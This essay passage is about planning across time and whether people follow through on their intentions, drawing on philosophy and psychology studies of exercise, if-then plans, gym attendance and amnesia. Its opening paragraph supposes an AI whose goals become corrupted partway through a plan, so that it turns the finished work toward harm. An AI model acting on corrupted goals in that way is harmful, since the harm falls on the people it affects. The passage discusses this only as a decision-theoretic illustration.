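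Yudkowsky made a related point about machines in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). An AI judges possible futures by its present goals, so it would not identify with a future self whose goals had been corrupted. It would still have to predict what that self would do, because an opponent can use a half-finished plan. In the small job, finishing is worth 16 after the first step. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the agent's goals will be corrupted by then. If the corrupted self just stopped, starting would be worth −2 + 0.7 × 16 = 9.2. If it used the completed step to do 10 worth of harm, starting would be worth 6.2. If it did 40 worth of harm, starting would be worth −2.8, so the agent should not start.

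### Whose act it is

The well gets finished if somebody takes the later steps, whatever anyone expected on Monday. To decide on Monday whether to start, the farmer needs only a good enough estimate of the chance that somebody will take them. Whether lining the shaft is *her* act is a separate question. On Friday, her daughter might line it, or the farmer might do it herself, either because she remembers her decision and carries on or because she has forgotten it and decides afresh when she sees the hole. The chance that the shaft gets lined could be the same in all three cases, and so could the value of starting.

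For Ferrero, the difference is whose work the finished well is. If separate selves each contribute for their own reasons, the well is the work of a "we", as if neighbours had built it together. When the selves share a standpoint, one lasting person, an "I", did each day's labour. The forgetful farmer is somewhere in between, because she has the same aims as on Monday but, as far as she knows, isn't continuing anything. A farmer who lines the shaft only because her earlier self arranged a fine is being managed by that earlier self, even if she arranged it for her own good.

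In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman separates the assumption that the same person lasts throughout an action from the assumption that the action is a single performance. He thinks a theory of self-government over time should explain what makes the action a single performance, but need not settle whether the earlier and later selves are the same person. As in his comparison of intending to telling a story, the later self's trust in the earlier one connects the intention to the later act.

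The still later self who is supposed to look back without regret need not ever exist. Hinchman imagines somebody about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. Before she goes, she plans to spend a week showing them how much she loves them. She knows she will soon regret doing this, and always will, but that doesn't stop her from forming the intention or give her a reason to drop it. The standpoint that counts continues the thinking behind her plan, and she expects the cult to destroy that standpoint. She still has to trust the decision during the week itself, though.

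He also considers an addict who hates his addiction but makes elaborate plans to get his next supply. These plans can be stable and successful. But if the addict is divided deeply enough, his actions may not be fully his own, even though he has the same body throughout, remembers every step and follows through on his plans.

It may not matter much who takes the last step in building the farmer's well, since her daughter can fit the pump. But some goals include who does the work. If the farmer wants to run a marathon or apologize to someone, her daughter can't do it for her. The farmer has to take the later steps herself, so being the same person is part of the goal.

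## What studies of people show

Someone who wants to run a marathon has to do the training herself, and researchers can count how often people like her train. Missing a step does less harm in most of the activities they study than in a linear plan. A single run, for example, does some good even if no other follows it. But the results give some idea of how far people can rely on their later selves, and of what helps them follow through.

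### How often people act on their intentions

The usual method is to ask people what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46 per cent of people who intended to exercise did not. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), a survey of 1,670 students, the figure was 35 per cent, but the survey asked whether students were *currently* active and did not check later whether they had done what they intended.

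Neither figure is a follow-through probability, because both count people who never took a first step as failures.

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combines 465 studies and finds an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In studies that also accounted for past behaviour, the figure was 0.22. Intentions therefore help predict what people will do, even when their past behaviour is known.

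People may intend what they were going to do anyway, so experiments are better evidence that intentions affect behaviour. Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another), and behaviour changed by 0.36. In a smaller set of 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour changed by only 0.15.

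These experiments don't settle the dispute between Bratman and Sripada over whether an intention has any effect of its own. Whatever persuades someone to intend to exercise usually does so by making exercise seem more worthwhile, so her values change along with her intention.

Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 among people with relatively unstable ones. Bratman would expect this, though a stable intention may also be a sign of stable values. Intentions often change, too. Jekauc and colleagues report that about half the variation in intentions to exercise in one study, and 71 per cent in another, was variation within the same person over time. Part of the gap between intention and action may therefore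 arise because people no longer have the intentions they reported. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class. A farmer asked a similar question about her shaft might say yes on Monday and no on Thursday, and researchers who asked only on Monday would record that she failed to act on her intention.

People give different reasons for not following through. Prestwich (2015) reports one study in which 70 per cent said they had forgotten and another in which 45 per cent said they were too busy. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot what they intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention. Other people have second thoughts when the time comes, often because they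 didn't foresee how hungry or agitated they would be.

Sheeran and Webb also discuss goals that require several actions in sequence, the closest this research comes to a linear plan. Using a condom, for example, requires having one available and agreeing with a partner to use it. People who strongly intend to use one may still not take these earlier steps.

### If-then plans

An if-then plan names a situation and what the person will do when it arises, such as "if it is Monday at eight, I will run". Psychologists call this an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that it links a cue firmly to a response, so that the situation triggers the action. The cyclist who keeps riding past the library could plan to turn left if he reaches the traffic lights. If the plan works, he turns when he sees the lights, without having to think of his library books. This is close to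 programmatic planning, except that the cyclist sets up the response himself.

The best-known evidence is *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006), which combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people who made if-then plans did better than people who didn't by 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). Gollwitzer and Oettingen add that this gain comes on top of any gain from having the goal.

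In *The when and how of planning*, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025) analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the tests measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people were highly motivated, and when people rehearsed them.

Suppose half of all people take a certain step without an if-then plan. If people's readiness to act follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.27 would raise that share to about 61 per cent, and an effect of 0.66 to about 75 per cent. Starting the small three-step job is worth 1.5 to someone with an even chance of continuing at each stage. It would be worth about 3.5 with a 61 per cent chance and about 6.6 with a 75 per cent chance. That would be a large gain from a sentence or two of planning, provided the plan helped as much at the third step as at the second.

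Planning may help less than some studies suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health behaviour in which the effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect how people report their behaviour rather than a change in it. *The Best Laid Plans* describes a failed attempt to replicate a laboratory finding that if-then plans made people react faster in a computer task.

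Large trials outside the laboratory have had mixed results. *The limits of simple implementation intentions* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2018) reviews several successful ones. Asking people to plan increased voting in a trial with 287,228 people and flu vaccination in one with 3,272. In the vaccination trial, the effect appeared only when people planned a time as well as a date, and only at sites that offered the vaccine on a single day.

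Carrera and colleagues then tried a similar prompt on something people do repeatedly. They randomly divided 877 members of a gym into two groups. One group filled in a form with the days and hours they planned to exercise over the next two weeks, and could have the times sent to their online calendars. The other group recalled their workouts from the previous two weeks. The planners went to the gym 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. After allowing for earlier attendance and other differences, Carrera and colleagues could rule out a benefit of more than about 2 per cent. The prompt didn't help even those who had said planning might get them to the gym more often. Forgetting probably doesn't explain why the prompt failed, since people who used online calendars, and could get reminders, didn't clearly benefit either.

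Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, ran an even larger test, trying several short exercises with a quarter of a million students in 247 online courses. In one exercise, students described when and how they would fit the coursework into their lives, according to Young (2020) in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*. This had worked well in a few earlier courses, and the team expected it to work again. Exercises of this kind made students more active in the first few weeks, but no more likely to finish the course.

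A course is more like the well than a gym visit is, at least for a student who mainly wants the certificate. The planning exercise may leave such a student worse off if it only delays quitting, since quitting late is worse than quitting early. In the small job, if planning raised the chance of taking the second step from 0.5 to 0.8 but left the chance of finishing at 0.25, the value of starting would fall from 1.5 to 0.9. Students who want to learn something are better off, since they keep what they learn in the extra weeks.

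Planning can still help with repeated actions. In *Using a volitional help sheet to increase university students' attendance*, a randomised trial, Elliott, McGroarty and Robertson found that a sheet for making if-then plans raised lecture attendance over an 11-week term. Rehearsing the plans did not raise it further, contrary to the general pattern in the 642 tests. On the gym form, people stated only when they would go, whereas an if-then plan can also cover what to do when an obstacle comes up. Carrera and colleagues suggest another difference, which is that someone who skips the gym can always tell herself she will go later, but someone who misses the only day for a flu jab has no later chance to get one. If they are right, the farmer will probably gain more by fixing an hour for lining the shaft on the one day the mason is free to help than by scheduling two weeks of digging.

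### Plans compared with what people did

Members of the gym study's planning group planned an average of 7.04 visits and made 2.33, about a third as many. Their plans were still some guide to what they did, because they were more than twice as likely to turn up on a day they had chosen as on one they hadn't.

Carrera and colleagues also checked how well people's plans and their attendance over the previous two weeks predicted the number of visits.

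| Information used, besides age, sex and similar details | Share of the variation in visits explained |
|---|---|
| Planned visits | 17% |
| Past visits | 38% |
| Both | 43% |

A gym member who ignored her past attendance would have discarded a better predictor of her visits than her plan, though Marušić thinks that relying on such a record can be a way of evading a decision. The last row gives modest support to Joyce's point that a person also knows which way she is leaning. Among people with the same past attendance, those who planned one more visit made about 0.19 more visits on average. When a choice is still days away, it seems sensible to start from the record and adjust the forecast a little towards the plan.

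However, the form asked people when they planned to exercise, and some may have knowingly planned more than they expected to do. That can be a reasonable strategy. Sheeran and Webb cite a study in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones, and performed better as a result. If that had happened at the gym, the planners should have gone more often than the comparison group, but they didn't. The gym study is therefore good evidence that people's plans are a poor guide to how much they will do, but weaker evidence that people predict their own behavior badly. To test that, researchers would have to ask for a prediction separately from the plan.

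### Valuing a future one cannot picture

A man whom researchers call K.C. could not imagine his own future actions. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, a motorcycle accident in 1981 left him with almost no hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering events. His intelligence was intact, and he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about his own life. But he couldn't recall any event he had lived through or picture a future one. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as blank.

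In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) tested whether K.C. would take whatever he could have immediately by offering him choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. He gave less weight to more distant rewards, as most people do, and at a rate within the normal range. *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports that this held for sums of 100 and 2,000 dollars over delays of up to ten years, compared with about 18 people of similar age. Three other people with less severe amnesia also chose much as healthy people do. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored lower than 99 per cent of people for living for present pleasure.

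A single clear case of someone valuing a distant reward without picturing it is enough to refute the claim that nobody can. Picturing the future may still make a difference to people who can do it. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined spending a future reward, but people with amnesia did not. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) found that recalling past events did not reliably make people more patient. It did so by one measure but not another in their first experiment, and had no effect in the third.

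The evidence from other illnesses is less clear. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that patients with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment discount the future more steeply if they have more trouble remembering events and imagining future ones. But Alzheimer's disease damages many abilities besides memory, so it is hard to know which loss causes the steeper discounting.

K.C.'s choices reveal little about whether he could have carried out a plan. Once he had chosen the larger hypothetical reward, he had nothing more to do, and he could forget the conversation without losing the reward. The farmer's reward, by contrast, depends on what she does on Friday. In terms of the small job, the experiments suggest that K.C. could judge what the finished result was worth to him, but they didn't measure how likely he was to take the second step. He would presumably have needed a reminder, such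 as a note or a half-built well in plain view.

He might also have found it hard to learn how reliable he was. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a card game in which players gradually learn which decks pay best. Patients with damage to the hippocampus never came to prefer the better decks, even when there was no delay between choices. A planner with the same difficulty might keep starting to dig new wells without learning that she doesn't finish them.

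K.C. had, however, learned something about himself since his accident. Before the accident, he was a daredevil who worked for rock bands, and afterwards he was calm and quiet. When Tulving asked him to describe his character, he described himself as he was after the accident. So people can update some of their self-model without remembering the events that changed them. Likewise, a farmer could know that she tends to give up on wells even if she couldn't describe any she had abandoned.

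### Feeling close to the future self

Psychologists have asked whether people care less about a future self they feel less connected to, as Parfit thought they reasonably could. In 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and asked which pair best represented how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. Those who chose circles with more overlap were more willing to wait for larger sums of money. They also had more savings, even after the researchers accounted for age and education.

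This is only a correlation. A secure job might make someone both richer and more confident that her life will go on much as it is, and having savings might make it easier for her to identify with her future self.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets which treatment. In 2011, Hershfield and other colleagues used virtual reality to show people either their present face or a digitally aged version of it. Those who saw the older face set aside about twice as much of an imaginary 1,000 dollars for retirement as the others did. In the same year, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had students who were about to graduate read either that graduation transforms the core of a person's identity or that the core stays much the same. Students led to expect more change were less willing to wait for a larger reward.

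The second experiment is closer to Parfit's idea than the one with aged portraits, which may make old age more vivid without making people feel more connected to their future selves. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people's sense of their future selves can affect how patient they are, but they don't show that caring less about a future self is reasonable.

Caring about one's future self is separate from trusting her to finish the job. After the first step of the small job, finishing is worth 16. Someone who gave everything after today only a tenth of its full weight would value starting at −2 + 1.6 = −0.4, so she would leave the job alone even if she were certain she would finish it. If a portrait raised that weight to a half, starting would be worth 6. But she would still have to feel the same way when the second step came. The people in these experiments made their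 choices soon after they had seen the face or read the passage.

Other research links people's sense of who they are more directly to follow-through. Sheeran and Webb report that people who see exercise as an important part of themselves are better at acting on their intentions to exercise. Those people may also have had more practice, so their self-image may not be the cause. But when someone intends to do something because of the kind of person she wants to be, she becomes less likely to do it if other people notice the intention. Sheeran and Webb attribute this to her already feeling like that kind of person. A farmer who promises her neighbour water has given herself a reason to finish the well. But if she mainly wants to be known as a woman who digs her own wells, she might do better not to mention her plan until the pump is working.
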